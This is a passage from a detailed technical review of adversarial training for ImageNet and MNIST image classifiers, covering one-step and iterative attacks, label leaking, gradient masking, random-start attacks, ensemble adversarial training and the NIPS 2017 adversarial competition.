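| Iterative least-likely-class | Adversarial | 77.4 | 29.1 | 7.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| BIM | Normal | 78.3 | 31.4 | 28.1 | 26.4 | 25.9 |
| BIM | Adversarial | 77.4 | 30.0 | 25.2 | 23.5 | 23.2 |

The defence seemed nearly complete against the attack used in training. At ε = 8, adversarial training raised accuracy from 27.2% to 74.5%, about 3 points below the trained network's clean accuracy, and raised top-5 accuracy from 55.1% to 92.0%. Clean accuracy fell from 78.4% to 77.6%.

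The iterative version of the same attack removed almost all of this robustness. At ε = 8, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 3.0% and the normally trained network's was 1.8%. At ε = 2, the iterative attack takes only two or three steps of one level each, yet it reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy to 29.1%, compared with 73.5% after a single step of two levels. Tramèr and colleagues later found that the network failed because it had learned to make the one-step attack weak.

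Under BIM, the adversarially trained network was slightly less accurate than the undefended one, at 23.5% against 26.4% for ε = 8. With 50,000 test images, the 3-point gap is too large to come from the choice of images, but it might come from differences between training runs. A second network trained on the same one-step attack, from the paper's comparison of activation functions, scored 21.5%. In the paper's transfer experiments, two other undefended Inception v3 networks correctly classified 22% and 21% of 1,000 images under BIM at ε = 16, below the adversarially trained network's 23.2%. It is safer to conclude that adversarial training made no difference against BIM than that it did harm.

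Adversarial training slightly reduced the ImageNet classifier's accuracy on clean images, whereas earlier experiments on small datasets had found an improvement. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that adversarial training acts as a regulariser, a constraint that stops a network from fitting its training images too closely. This helps when labelled images are few and the network has nearly memorised them. On ImageNet, good networks still make many errors on the training images, so the constraint can hurt accuracy more than it helps.

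They recommended adversarial training wherever security matters, saying it offered more security than any other known defence. Their own table shows that it offered little against an attacker who has the weights and can compute a few more gradients. They also found that iterative attacks transfer less easily between networks, and counted this as indirect protection against attackers without the weights.

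### Why BIM left so much accuracy

The adversarially trained network kept far more accuracy under BIM than under the iterative least-likely-class attack. The undefended network did too, so adversarial training did not create the gap.

One possibility is that BIM gets stuck at a local optimum. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that an iterative attack with full knowledge of the network should always beat a one-step attack, and that if it doesn't, it has probably stopped at such a point. BIM did beat FGSM on the undefended network, so it passes that test. But getting stuck at a minor peak of the loss, like the corner at (−1, 1) in the two-pixel example, would also explain why an attack with a fixed distant target found errors that BIM missed. It would not explain why Inception v3 has so many such peaks.

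Label smoothing could be a reason. With K classes and a smoothing factor s, this common training technique changes the target for the true class from 1 to 1 − s + s/K and the target for every other class from 0 to s/K. Inception v3 uses it by default. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports that label smoothing can make untargeted gradient attacks fail. A CIFAR-10 network trained on clean images with a smoothing factor of 0.9 kept about 75% accuracy under 20-step PGD with a budget of 8/255 (pixel values scaled from 0 to 1), while the same kind of network trained without smoothing fell to 0%.

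Most of that robustness was illusory. An attack that tried a different target class at each restart reduced accuracy to 25.0%, and one that chose starting points that produced varied outputs reduced it to 0.15%. As on ImageNet, the plain untargeted attack had missed changes that cause misclassification.

Still, several findings count against applying the label-smoothing explanation to Inception v3. Fu and colleagues saw a marked effect only with smoothing factors above 0.3, and the usual factor for Inception v3 is 0.1. Kurakin and colleagues found that switching off label smoothing, dropout (another regulariser) or both raised accuracy on attacked images by 1 to 1.5 points, when it should have fallen if the explanation were right. Dong and colleagues found that BIM fooled their Inception v3 network on every image tested. Label smoothing therefore explains at most part of the gap, which may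 be specific to the 2016 set-up.

The cause matters little for judging the defence, which depends on the lowest accuracy that any attack reached. At ε = 8 that was 3.0%, compared with 23.5% under BIM.

### Label leaking

The FGSM-trained network's accuracies show how misleading a one-step test can be. After a full run of 150,000 iterations, the network classified 76.6% of clean images correctly and 88.7% of images attacked with FGSM at ε = 8. The attack must therefore have corrected the network's predictions on at least 12% of all images, which is more than half of the network's errors on clean images.

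Kurakin and colleagues attribute this to FGSM's use of the true label. For example, a network might confidently classify a photograph of a malamute as a husky. To raise the loss, FGSM must make "malamute" even less probable, so it changes the pixels in a pattern that depends on the malamute class. The pattern therefore indicates the true class, even though the network's own answer did not. If training repeatedly pairs such patterns with their true labels, the network can learn to recognise the pattern and answer "malamute".

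A label counts as leaked when the network correctly classifies an image attacked using the true label but misclassifies the same image attacked without it. Replacing the true label in the attack removed the effect. The least-likely-class attack takes its target from the network's output, so its pattern cannot reveal a label that the network had no information about. With the same settings, a network trained and tested on that attack had an accuracy of 77.3% on clean images and 73.4% on images attacked at ε = 8.

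Iterative attacks did not show the effect either, even though BIM uses the true label at every step. Kurakin and colleagues presume that many steps produce results too varied for the network to recognise. FGSM adds a single sign pattern computed at the clean image, whereas BIM at ε = 16 adds as many as 20 patterns, each dependent on the image produced by the previous steps, and clips the sum.

The older MNIST network of Goodfellow and colleagues also leaked labels. At ε = 0.3 (scale 0 to 1) it leaked 79 of the 10,000 test labels, more than at any other ε. Nobody had noticed because the attack caused many more errors than the leak corrected, which kept accuracy under attack below clean accuracy.

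*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) challenges the explanation. It reports higher accuracy on attacked images than on clean ones, even when the attack does not use the true label, and treats the effect as a natural result of training on one-step attacks. On this account, a full step along the gradient of the clean image lowers the trained network's loss, much as FGSM did in the two-pixel example, so the network can do better on attacked images without any hidden message.

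Some of the ImageNet figures fit this second account. One network, trained with half of each batch attacked, scored 73.8% at ε = 2 and 76.1% at ε = 8 under the one-step least-likely-class attack, which does not use the true label. A larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does, so a good attack should never become less successful as ε grows. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* also recommends checking for this. The rise in accuracy is only 2.3 points, and accuracy stays below the clean 77.6%. Both mechanisms may have been at work, with the true label responsible for the much larger effect in the FGSM-trained network.

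For testing, Kurakin and colleagues advised against FGSM with the true label and suggested using the network's most likely label instead. This prevents the leak, but a one-step test can still greatly overstate robustness. The same network scored 74.5% on a one-step test without leaking and 3.0% under a stronger attack with the same budget.

### Larger networks and other activation functions

Kurakin and colleagues also examined whether larger networks gain more from adversarial training. They first made the network deeper by adding two Inception blocks, the groups of layers it is built from. After training on one-step attacks, the deeper network had 75.6% accuracy under the one-step least-likely-class attack at ε = 8, about a point higher than the standard network. Adversarial training lowered its accuracy on clean images by 0.6 points, compared with 0.8 for the standard network.

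Adding blocks changes several things at once, so the researchers ran a second experiment that varied only the network's width. They multiplied the number of filters, the small pattern detectors in each convolutional layer, by a factor ρ between 0.5 and 2. Doubling the filters in every layer roughly quadruples the number of weights, because each filter also has twice as many inputs, so the largest network had about sixteen times as many weights as the smallest. For each ρ, they trained one network normally and one on one-step least-likely-class attacks.

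Larger networks also did better on clean images, so robustness was measured as the ratio of accuracy on attacked images to accuracy on clean ones. A ratio of 1 means that the attack does not reduce accuracy. Label leaking can raise the ratio above 1, and it reached 1.16 for the FGSM-trained network at ε = 8.

Among normally trained networks, one of intermediate size had the highest ratio. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the largest networks may overfit in some respect. Among adversarially trained networks, the ratio under one-step attacks rose steadily with size and approached 1 at ρ = 2. The ratio under iterative attacks also tended to rise with size, but it did not come near 1 for any network.

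The rise towards 1 is less impressive given that the standard-sized network in the main table already has a ratio of 0.96 under the one-step attack at ε = 8. But its ratio is 0.04 under the iterative least-likely-class attack.

Changing the activation function, the simple non-linear operation applied after each layer's sums, had more effect on some iterative results. Instead of the usual ReLU, they tried several alternatives, including one that they call ReluDecay:

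ReluDecay(x) = relu(x) / (1 + β · relu(x)²)

For positive inputs, this function rises and then falls back towards zero, and β controls how soon it falls. All the networks in this comparison were trained on one-step least-likely-class attacks. The table gives their top-1 accuracy in percent.

| Test attack | Activation | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step least-likely-class | ReLU | 77.5 | 74.6 | 75.1 | 75.5 | 74.5 |
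| One-step least-likely-class | ReluDecay, β = 0.1 | 75.3 | 67.5 | 67.5 | 67.0 | 64.8 |
| Iterative least-likely-class | ReLU | 77.5 | 30.2 | 8.0 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| Iterative least-likely-class | ReluDecay, β = 0.1 | 75.3 | 47.0 | 25.8 | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| BIM | ReLU | 77.5 | 28.4 | 23.2 | 21.5 | 21.0 |
| BIM | ReluDecay, β = 0.1 | 75.3 | 26.7 | 20.6 | 16.5 | 15.2 |

Kurakin and colleagues suggest that such functions could serve as an additional defence against iterative attacks. At ε = 4, ReluDecay raised accuracy under the iterative least-likely-class attack from 8.0% to 25.8%. But BIM became more successful, and an attacker can pick whichever attack works better. The lower of the two accuracies rose by about 13 points at ε = 4 and 3 points at ε = 8, and fell slightly at ε = 2. ReluDecay also lowered clean accuracy by 2 points and accuracy under the one-step attack by 7 to 10 points.

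### The attempt to train on iterative attacks

If one-step training protects only against one-step attacks, the obvious next step is to train on iterative ones. Kurakin and colleagues tried this, but it did not make the network robust, and they could not stop it from significantly reducing accuracy on clean images. The paper describes the attempt in three sentences and gives no accuracies, budgets or numbers of steps.

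Computation was one obstacle to training on iterative attacks. With one-step attacks on half of each batch, training takes roughly 1.5 times as many passes through the network as ordinary training. With the 20 steps that their rule sets for ε = 16, it would take about 11 times as many. Smaller budgets need fewer steps, but even an average of 8 would take five times as many passes as ordinary training, which already ran on 50 machines.

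They conjectured that "much larger models" might be necessary to achieve robustness to such a large class of inputs. The reasoning is that a network trained on iterative attacks has to handle a far wider range of changes to each image than the one predictable change it would face in training on one-step attacks. Their width experiment gives this some indirect support, because larger networks tended to do better under iterative attacks. However, every adversarially trained network in that experiment was trained on one-step attacks, and the largest were still far from robust.

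In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues still described attempts to make ImageNet classifiers robust to white-box attacks as unsuccessful, and repeated the conjecture about size. By then, Mądry and colleagues had succeeded with iterative training on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the images and networks are much smaller and each step needs far less computation.

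## Why the ImageNet network trained on one-step attacks failed

In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues, including Kurakin and Goodfellow, examined the same trained Inception v3 network. They also trained a second network, Inception ResNet v2, in the same way to see whether the failure would recur. They concluded that training had changed the network so that the one-step attack picked harmless perturbations.

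### Two solutions with the same training loss

Adversarial training should minimise the worst loss within the budget. One-step training substitutes the loss that FGSM reaches:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ L(θ, x_FGSM, y) ]

The weights θ enter twice, once through the loss and once through the attacked image x_FGSM, which depends on the network's own gradient. Tramèr and colleagues argue that a flexible enough network can therefore bring this average close to zero in two very different ways:

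- Robust solution: L(θ, x_FGSM, y) ≈ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ 0. No permitted change does harm.
- Degenerate solution: L(θ, x_FGSM, y) ≪ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y). Harmful changes exist, but FGSM does not find them.

A classifier with a single pixel is enough to show the difference. Let t be the change to the pixel, with a budget of 1, and let straight lines join these values of the loss:

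| Change t | −1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

At the unmodified pixel, t = 0, the loss is 0.1 and has a slope of +1. FGSM therefore moves to t = 1, where the loss is 0, although the loss at t = −1 is 5. The training loss is then 0, the same as for a network with zero loss over the whole range. If the slope near t = 0 were negative, FGSM would move to t = −1 and the training loss would be 5.

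Each weight update treats the attacked image as fixed, so it lowers the loss at that image without regard to where the next attack will go. Training therefore does not directly optimize for the degenerate solution, but nothing in it corrects a misdirected attack either. Once FGSM always moves the pixel to t = 1, training never uses an image near t = −1, and the high loss there can persist.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, found that the training loss differed little between a robust and a non-robust network. Pan trained a small network on CIFAR-10 using FGSM with a budget of 8/255 (scale 0 to 1). The network lost its robustness partway through training, but a running average of its weights stayed robust. Along the straight line from this average to the weights after the loss of robustness, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, while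 accuracy under ten-step PGD fell by a relative 69% to 77%.

### Signs that the attack had become weaker

A network could also withstand a one-step attack by learning to recognise its pattern. In that case the attacked images should still fool other networks. Tramèr and colleagues computed one-step least-likely-class images with ε = 16/256 (scale 0 to 1) on the undefended and the adversarially trained Inception v3, and tested both sets on an undefended Inception v4. Its error rate was 39.2% on the images from the undefended network and 31.1% on those from the trained one. The rates for an undefended Inception ResNet v2 were 38.0% and 30.8%. The images made with the trained network's gradient therefore fooled even undefended networks less often. Tramèr and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which a learning system raises its score in a way its designers did not intend.

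On 1,000 random test images, the one-step attack reached 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached on the undefended Inception v3, and 7% on the version trained on one-step attacks. For Inception ResNet v2, the same kind of training lowered the share from 17% to 8%. The iterative attack's loss is used as an estimate of the maximum possible loss, which is unknown. Because an iterative attack may itself miss the maximum, the one-step attack's true shares could be lower.

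When Tramèr and colleagues write that the attack gets "within 19%" of the optimum, they must mean that it attained 19% of the optimum. The phrase would normally mean that it attained 81%, but then a change to 7% would be an improvement, and they present it as a deterioration. Their next remark is then odd, because they call the attack a good candidate for training even though it missed four fifths of the loss on an undefended network.

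The accuracies that Kurakin and colleagues reported had already suggested that the one-step loss had fallen much further than the iterative loss, so the falling share adds little. Measurements of the gradient are more informative because they provide evidence about why the attack failed.

One of these compared the directions of the one-step and iterative perturbations by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for orthogonal ones. The average fell from 0.13 on the undefended Inception v3 to 0.02 on the trained one. If both attacks moved every pixel by the full budget, their signs would match at 56.5% of pixels on the undefended network and 51% on the trained one, compared with 50% by chance. The two perturbations would be identical on a linear model, so the undefended network was already far from linear within the budget.

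An attack can also fail because the gradient is close to zero. If the loss is flat around an image, the signs of the gradient carry little information. Tramèr and colleagues checked for this and found that the average norm, or length, of the gradient was 0.10 for the undefended network and 0.17 for the trained one. The trained network's loss was therefore steeper at the test images, so flatness alone does not explain the failure. Following the steeper slopes for a full step still did little harm.

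These averages may hide large differences between images. For 500 correctly classified images, Tramèr and colleagues looked for up to 100 mutually orthogonal perturbations that fooled the network and were partly aligned with its gradient. At ε = 10 and ε = 16 (scale 0 to 255), they found none for about 80% of images on the adversarially trained Inception v3, and at least 90 for most of the rest. On the undefended network, they found more than 50 for 30% of images. So gradient masking was strong for most images, but for a minority the gradient was still useful for finding many different perturbations that fooled the network.

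They also plotted the loss around individual images. Let g be the signs of the trained network's gradient, and let h be a list of signs orthogonal to g, taken from the gradient of another Inception network. The plot shows the loss at

x + ε₁ · g + ε₂ · h

with ε₁ and ε₂ on the horizontal axes and the loss as height. They chose h because attacks computed on the other network also fooled the trained one, so the plot includes a direction known to be harmful. The surface curves sharply close to the image, and its slope at the image is a poor guide to its shape further out. Each plot covers only two directions out of hundreds of thousands, and the paper shows just a few images, so the plots illustrate the curvature without establishing how common it is.

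### A random step before the gradient step

If the misleading slope is confined to the immediate surroundings of the image, an attack can avoid it by computing the gradient a little way off. Tramèr and colleagues called this attack R+FGSM. It first moves every pixel by α in a random direction and then takes one gradient step with the rest of the budget:

x′ = x + α · sign(N(0, I))

x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇L(θ, x′, y))

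Here N(0, I) stands for independent random numbers from a normal distribution, one for each pixel, and the gradient is with respect to x′. The least-likely-class variant, R+Step-LL, replaces the second line by

x_adv = x′ − (ε − α) · sign(∇L(θ, x′, y_LL))

No pixel changes by more than ε, and the attack computes only one gradient. The ImageNet tests used α = ε/2, so a pixel changes by the full ε if its random step and gradient step have the same sign, and returns to its original value if they have opposite signs. About half of the pixels therefore end up unchanged, which should make the attack weaker than FGSM.

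In the one-pixel example, a random step of 0.5 goes to t = −0.5 half the time. The loss there rises as t decreases, so the gradient step reaches t = −1, where the loss is 5. If the random step goes to t = 0.5, the gradient step returns to 0 and the attack fails. An attack that takes two gradient steps of 0.5 from the unmodified pixel always fails, because it moves to t = 0.5 and then back to 0.

The table gives top-1 error rates in percent on 10,000 random ImageNet images with ε = 16/256 (scale 0 to 1). All three attacks target the least likely class.

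| Network | One step | Random step, then one gradient step | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4, undefended | 60.2 | 70.5 | 78.5 |
| Inception v3, undefended | 69.6 | 80.0 | 86.3 |
| Inception v3, trained | 26.6 | 64.8 | 58.3 |
| Inception ResNet v2, undefended | 50.7 | 56.3 | 69.9 |
| Inception ResNet v2, trained | 21.4 | 37.5 | 41.6 |

The adversarially trained Inception v3 misclassified 22.0% of clean images, and the ordinary one-step attack raised that error rate by fewer than 5 points. Adding a random step before the attack removed most of this apparent robustness without any extra gradient computation. The error rate rose to 64.8%, close to the 69.6% that the ordinary attack caused on the undefended network.

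The random first step also caused more errors on this network than a first step along the gradient, which led to an error rate of 58.3%. Tramèr and colleagues conclude from this that the trained network's local gradients are "worse than random directions" for finding adversarial examples. On the trained Inception ResNet v2, however, the gradient first step caused more errors than the random one (41.6% against 37.5%), so the conclusion holds for only one of their two trained ImageNet networks. Even there it applies only to the first step. Both attacks use a gradient for the second step, and random noise alone does little harm.

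The gradient at the image became less useful to an attacker on both networks after adversarial training. On Inception v3, taking the first step along the gradient instead of at random raised the error rate by 6.3 points before the training and lowered it by 6.5 points afterwards. On Inception ResNet v2, the gradient step's advantage over a random step shrank from 13.6 points to 4.1.

The random step may also help by making the perturbation shorter on average. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, argue that this is the main reason a random start improves one-step training, because a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. R+Step-LL likewise has a gradient step of only half the budget. But Kurakin and colleagues' results suggest that shortening the step is not enough, and that where the attack computes its gradient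 matters too. Halving the budget of the plain one-step attack from 16 to 8 raised the undefended network's error rate by about 2 points and slightly lowered the trained network's, whereas adding the random step raised them by about 10 and 38 points respectively.

### The same tests on MNIST

Tramèr and colleagues repeated the tests on MNIST with small networks trained on FGSM at ε = 0.3 (pixel values from 0 to 1). They used the predicted label in the training attack to avoid label leaking. The first two columns show FGSM's loss as a percentage of the iterative attack's loss, and the last two show the adversarially trained networks' error rates in percent.

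| Network | Share, normal training | Share, adversarial training | Error under FGSM | Error under R+FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, convolutional | 17 | 0 | 2.2 | 14.8 |
| B, convolutional with input dropout | 25 | 8 | 11.6 | 11.1 |
| B without input dropout | 23 | 1 | 4.3 | 40.6 |
| C, convolutional | 25 | 0 | 3.7 | 17.1 |
| D, fully connected | 49 | 16 | 25.5 | 47.5 |

Adversarial training made FGSM weaker on every network, and the random step made the attack stronger again on all but one. The exception used input dropout, which sets randomly chosen pixels to zero during training. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that this varies the perturbations enough to hinder the degenerate solution, but adding input dropout to networks A, C and D helped only marginally. Network D, which they found to be very close to linear, kept the highest share. This fits the diagnosis, since a nearly linear network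 has little curvature that could misdirect a one-step attack.

Tramèr and colleagues trained network A on R+FGSM instead, for 100 passes through the MNIST training set. The network classified more than 90% of images correctly under R+FGSM, but only 18.0% under 20-step PGD. R+FGSM still uses a single gradient of the network being trained, so the weights can still affect the attack's strength. In a note added in 2020, Tramèr and colleagues qualify this result by citing Wong and colleagues, who obtained robust networks from a similar attack after tuning the sizes of its two steps. The 18.0% is therefore not a general limit for training with a random start.

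### How well the diagnosis holds up

Tramèr and colleagues say they demonstrate the degenerate minimum "formally and empirically", but formally they only state the two conditions. They do not prove that gradient training reaches this minimum, or show how often it does. Such a minimum plausibly exists, because a flexible network can bend its loss around a finite set of training images, much as in the one-pixel example. The ImageNet network was not exactly at such a minimum, since it still misclassified 26.6% of images under the one-step attack and its training loss included clean images as well as attacked ones.

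Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved a related result for networks with one convolutional layer, comparing the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point in the box around it. With random initial weights and idealised random images, the cosine between the two gradients is at least 0.5 in the limit of many filters and image patches. In that setting, the network starts without the misleading curvature and can only develop it during one-step training.

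Their experiments also show that a network needs less flexibility for this than the original argument suggests. They trained a one-layer network with just four filters on CIFAR-10, using FGSM with a budget of 10/255 on pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The network lost its robustness and its local linearity at the same time. One filter had become an edge detector that amplified faint noise, so tiny changes to the image switched many of the network's ReLUs on or off. When they set this filter to zero, the average cosine rose from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not identify comparable filters in deep networks.

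Later loss-surface plots agree with those of 2017. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (Vivek and Babu, 2020) plots the loss surface of a larger CIFAR-10 network at two stages of FGSM training. After 4,000 iterations the surface showed no sharp curvature, and FGSM reached nearly the same loss as PGD at 8/255. After 60,000 iterations the curvature was sharp and the gap in loss was large. A network trained on PGD showed neither sharp curvature nor a large gap at either stage. The second axis of these plots was a random direction, so the curvature does not depend on choosing a direction known to be harmful. *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2020) and *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) also report strongly curved surfaces after one-step training.

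*Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) adds that the loss can peak in the middle of the perturbation budget instead of at its edge. FGSM always moves to a corner of the box, so FGSM training never uses images from the interior. This alone does not explain why it fails, because Andriushchenko and Flammarion had already found that training on corners works when an iterative attack chooses them. They forced the result of ten-step PGD to a corner, and training on these images gave a robust accuracy of 50.6% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training and 0% for FGSM training.

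Other explanations concern how the network responds to the perturbation. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) attributes the failure to shortcuts that withstand only one-step attacks and distort the early layers most. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, liken it to a backdoor, in which a hidden trigger pattern determines the network's answer, and say that a systematic explanation is still missing. Such mechanisms may well contribute, but they cannot fully explain the failure of the ImageNet network, because one-step images made with it were also less harmful to networks that had learned no such shortcut or trigger.

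Li, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training*, extend the diagnosis to training on iterative attacks. They argue that such training flattens the loss around MNIST images, which keeps PGD from finding harmful changes. Their evidence does not support this for the limit used in training. A network trained with ε = 0.3 (scale 0 to 1) kept 92.5% accuracy under PGD and 91.3% under their new attack with the same limit. Its accuracy fell to 0% only when the new attack had a Euclidean limit, which permits different changes. They did not observe similar results on CIFAR-10.

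One-step training does not always lead to the degenerate solution. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, FGSM at first reached at least 95% of the average loss that PGD reached. Later in the same run, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random nearby point fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one pass through the training set. On ImageNet, they saw no such drop at budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. Kurakin and colleagues had trained their network with budgets of up to 16/255, which may have contributed to its failure. It is unknown whether that network was robust earlier in training, because Tramèr and colleagues measured it only after training had finished.

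## Attacks transferred from another network

The iterative attacks that defeated the ImageNet network trained on one-step attacks used that network's weights, which an outsider seldom has. An outsider can still use a transfer attack, which is computed on another network, called the source. In early tests of transfer attacks, iterative methods did worse than FGSM.

### Two ways to count transferred attacks

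In their study of adversarial training, Kurakin and colleagues also measured how well attacks transferred between four undefended ImageNet networks. Two were copies of Inception v3 that differed only in random initial weights and the order of training images. The others were an Inception v3 with a different activation function and an Inception v4. For each attack method and source network, they attacked 1,000 random test images with ε = 16 (on a scale of 0 to 255) and ran the altered images through the other networks.

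The table gives two measures of success, both in percent (top-1), with one Inception v3 as the source. The transfer rate is the share of images misclassified by the target, counting only those that the source classified correctly when clean and wrongly when attacked. This represents an attacker who checks each attacked image on the source and discards those that don't fool it. The error rate is the share of all 1,000 attacked images that the target misclassified, which represents an attacker who sends every image.

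| Attack | Error rate on the source | Transfer rate to the second Inception v3 | Error rate on the second Inception v3 | Transfer rate to Inception v4 | Error rate on Inception v4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65 | 56 | 52 | 47 | 45 |
| BIM | 78 | 46 | 51 | 33 | 42 |
| Iterative least-likely-class | 100 | 13 | 32 | 9 | 27 |

Between the two copies of Inception v3, FGSM's transfer rate is 10 points higher than BIM's, but its error rate is only one point higher, a gap that could easily be chance with 1,000 images. The gaps differ because BIM fools the source more often, so its lower transfer rate applies to more images. Inception v3 misclassifies about 22% of clean images, so FGSM newly fooled the source on roughly 43% of the images and BIM on roughly 56%. Multiplying these figures by the transfer rates shows that about 24% of all images fooled both networks under FGSM and about 26%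 under BIM.

FGSM still transferred better than BIM on other measures. The second Inception v3 left the true class out of its top five predictions for 28% of the FGSM images and 17% of the BIM images. When the source was the network with the different activation function, FGSM's top-1 error rates were 6 to 10 points higher than BIM's. The iterative least-likely-class attack transferred poorly by either measure. It fooled the source on nearly every image, but raised the second network's error rate only about 10 points above its rate on clean images.

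Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks overfit by adapting the image to the source's particular weights, which another network doesn't share. They did not test this. The smaller size of the iterative perturbations may also matter, as with the photographed images. In the same experiments, doubling ε from 8 to 16 added less than 1% to the number of images that fooled the source, but more than 20% to the number that also fooled the target.

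A result from Tramèr and colleagues also suggests that the size of the perturbation affects transfer. Their attack with a random first step, which leaves about half of the pixels unchanged, transferred less well than the ordinary one-step attack, although it takes only one gradient step and so cannot have overfit through repeated steps. On the Inception v3 trained on one-step attacks, adversarial images made using Inception v4 caused an error rate of 31.4% with the random step and 36.3% without it.

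### Why one-step training did not stop outsiders

Kurakin and colleagues inferred that one-step adversarial training indirectly protects a network against attackers who don't have its weights, because iterative attacks seldom transfer from another network and the training prepares the network to withstand one-step attacks.

Tramèr and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks had resisted one-step attacks in earlier tests largely because training had made the networks' own gradients misleading. An attacker can avoid this problem by computing the gradient on another network. They tested such transferred attacks with the one-step least-likely-class method on 10,000 test images, using ε = 16/256 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. The trained Inception v3 misclassified 26.6% of images attacked with its own gradient and 36.3% of those made on Inception v4. The trained Inception ResNet v2 misclassified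 21.4% of images attacked with its own gradient and 31.0% of those made on Inception v4.

So the attacker did better without the weights than with them, as in the small MNIST result of 2014, but by a much wider margin. The gap was wider still for their convolutional MNIST network C, which was trained on FGSM examples with ε = 0.3 (scale 0 to 1). Its error rate was 3.7% on FGSM examples computed on C itself and 29.3% on those computed on network B.

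One-step adversarial training gave some protection against attacks transferred from another network. An undefended Inception v3 misclassified 43.8% of the adversarial images made on Inception v4, 7.5 percentage points more than an Inception v3 with one-step training. This gain was far smaller than white-box tests had suggested.

### Ensemble adversarial training

A network can weaken the attack it trains on. One remedy is to compute some of the attacks on other networks, which Tramèr and colleagues called ensemble adversarial training. It needs a few ordinary networks, trained in advance, whose weights stay fixed. Each update then runs as follows.

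1. Draw a batch of 16 training images on each of 50 machines.
2. Choose a source at random, either the network in training or one of the fixed networks.
3. Compute one-step least-likely-class attacks on that source for half of the images, and put them in place of the originals.
4. Update the weights of the network in training on the mixed batch.

The network being trained can still weaken attacks made with its own gradient, but it cannot affect those from the fixed networks, so it can lower its loss on those images only by withstanding the attacks. The method can take less computation per batch than ordinary one-step training, because the fixed networks' gradients can be computed once for the whole training set and stored. Tramèr and colleagues did not store them, and halved the usual batch size so that all the networks would fit in memory. Inception v3 took 280 passes through the training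 set to converge, compared with 187 for one-step training.

The test attacks were generated on three networks not used in training, an Inception v4 and two ResNets. Five attacks, including BIM and PGD, were run on each network and on all three combined, giving 20 transferred attacks. The table gives top-1 error rates in percent with ε = 16/256 (on a scale of 0 to 1). The last column gives the highest error rate among the 20 attacks.

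| Network and training | Clean | One-step, own gradient | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, undefended | 22.0 | 69.6 | 51.2 |
| Inception v3, one-step | 22.0 | 26.6 | 40.8 |
| Inception v3, ensemble with two fixed networks | 23.6 | 30.0 | 34.0 |
| Inception v3, ensemble with three fixed networks | 24.2 | 43.3 | 33.4 |
| Inception ResNet v2, undefended | 19.6 | 50.7 | 44.4 |
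| Inception ResNet v2, one-step | 19.8 | 21.4 | 34.5 |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble with two fixed networks | 20.2 | 26.0 | 27.0 |

Ensemble training lowered the worst error of Inception v3 under transferred attacks from 40.8% to between 33.4% and 34.0%, but it also lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 to 2.2 points. For Inception ResNet v2, it lowered the worst transferred error by 7.5 points and reduced clean accuracy by only 0.4 points. Adding a third fixed network hardly helped against transferred attacks. It also raised the error under one-step attacks computed on the trained network itself from 30.0% to 43.3%, because fewer training batches contained those attacks. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that separating the attacks from the network being trained matters more than the variety of the attacks.

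The results on MNIST were less consistent. Training with one fixed network cut network C's worst error on transferred attacks from 29.3% to 17.2%, but raised it from 32.5% to 38.6% for network D, which is fully connected.

An attacker who had the weights could still defeat these networks. Their error rates under iterative attacks and the attack with a random first step were similar to those of the network trained on one-step attacks. Their gradients were more informative, however. On the Inception v3 trained with three fixed networks, the one-step attack reached 18% of the iterative attack's loss, compared with 7% after one-step training and 19% on the undefended network. Ensemble training thus removed much of the gradient masking, but it did not make the network robust to stronger attacks, which were not used in training.

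Tramèr and colleagues also give a theoretical bound for the error under a future transferred attack, for a network trained only on attacks from fixed networks. With probability at least 1 − p,

R_new ≤ R_train + disc + 2C_N + O(√(ln(1/p)/N))

R_train is the average loss on the N attacked training images, and R_new is the expected loss under the new attack. C_N measures how easily networks of this kind can fit random labels, and it shrinks as N grows. The remaining term, disc, measures how differently the new attack and the training attacks affect networks of this kind. Adding training images does not reduce it, so the bound gives little information about the loss under an attack unlike those used in training.

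### The NIPS 2017 competition

A competition at the machine learning conference NIPS in 2017 tested ensemble-trained networks against other people's attacks. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), who organised it for Google Brain, describe the rules and results in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*. Teams submitted attacks, which altered images without access to the target network, or defences, which classified the altered images. The organisers ran every attack against every defence, with a maximum change per pixel of 4, 8, 12 or 16 (on a scale of 0 to 255) and a limit of 500 seconds per 100 images. The final round had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences, and used 5,000 secret images.

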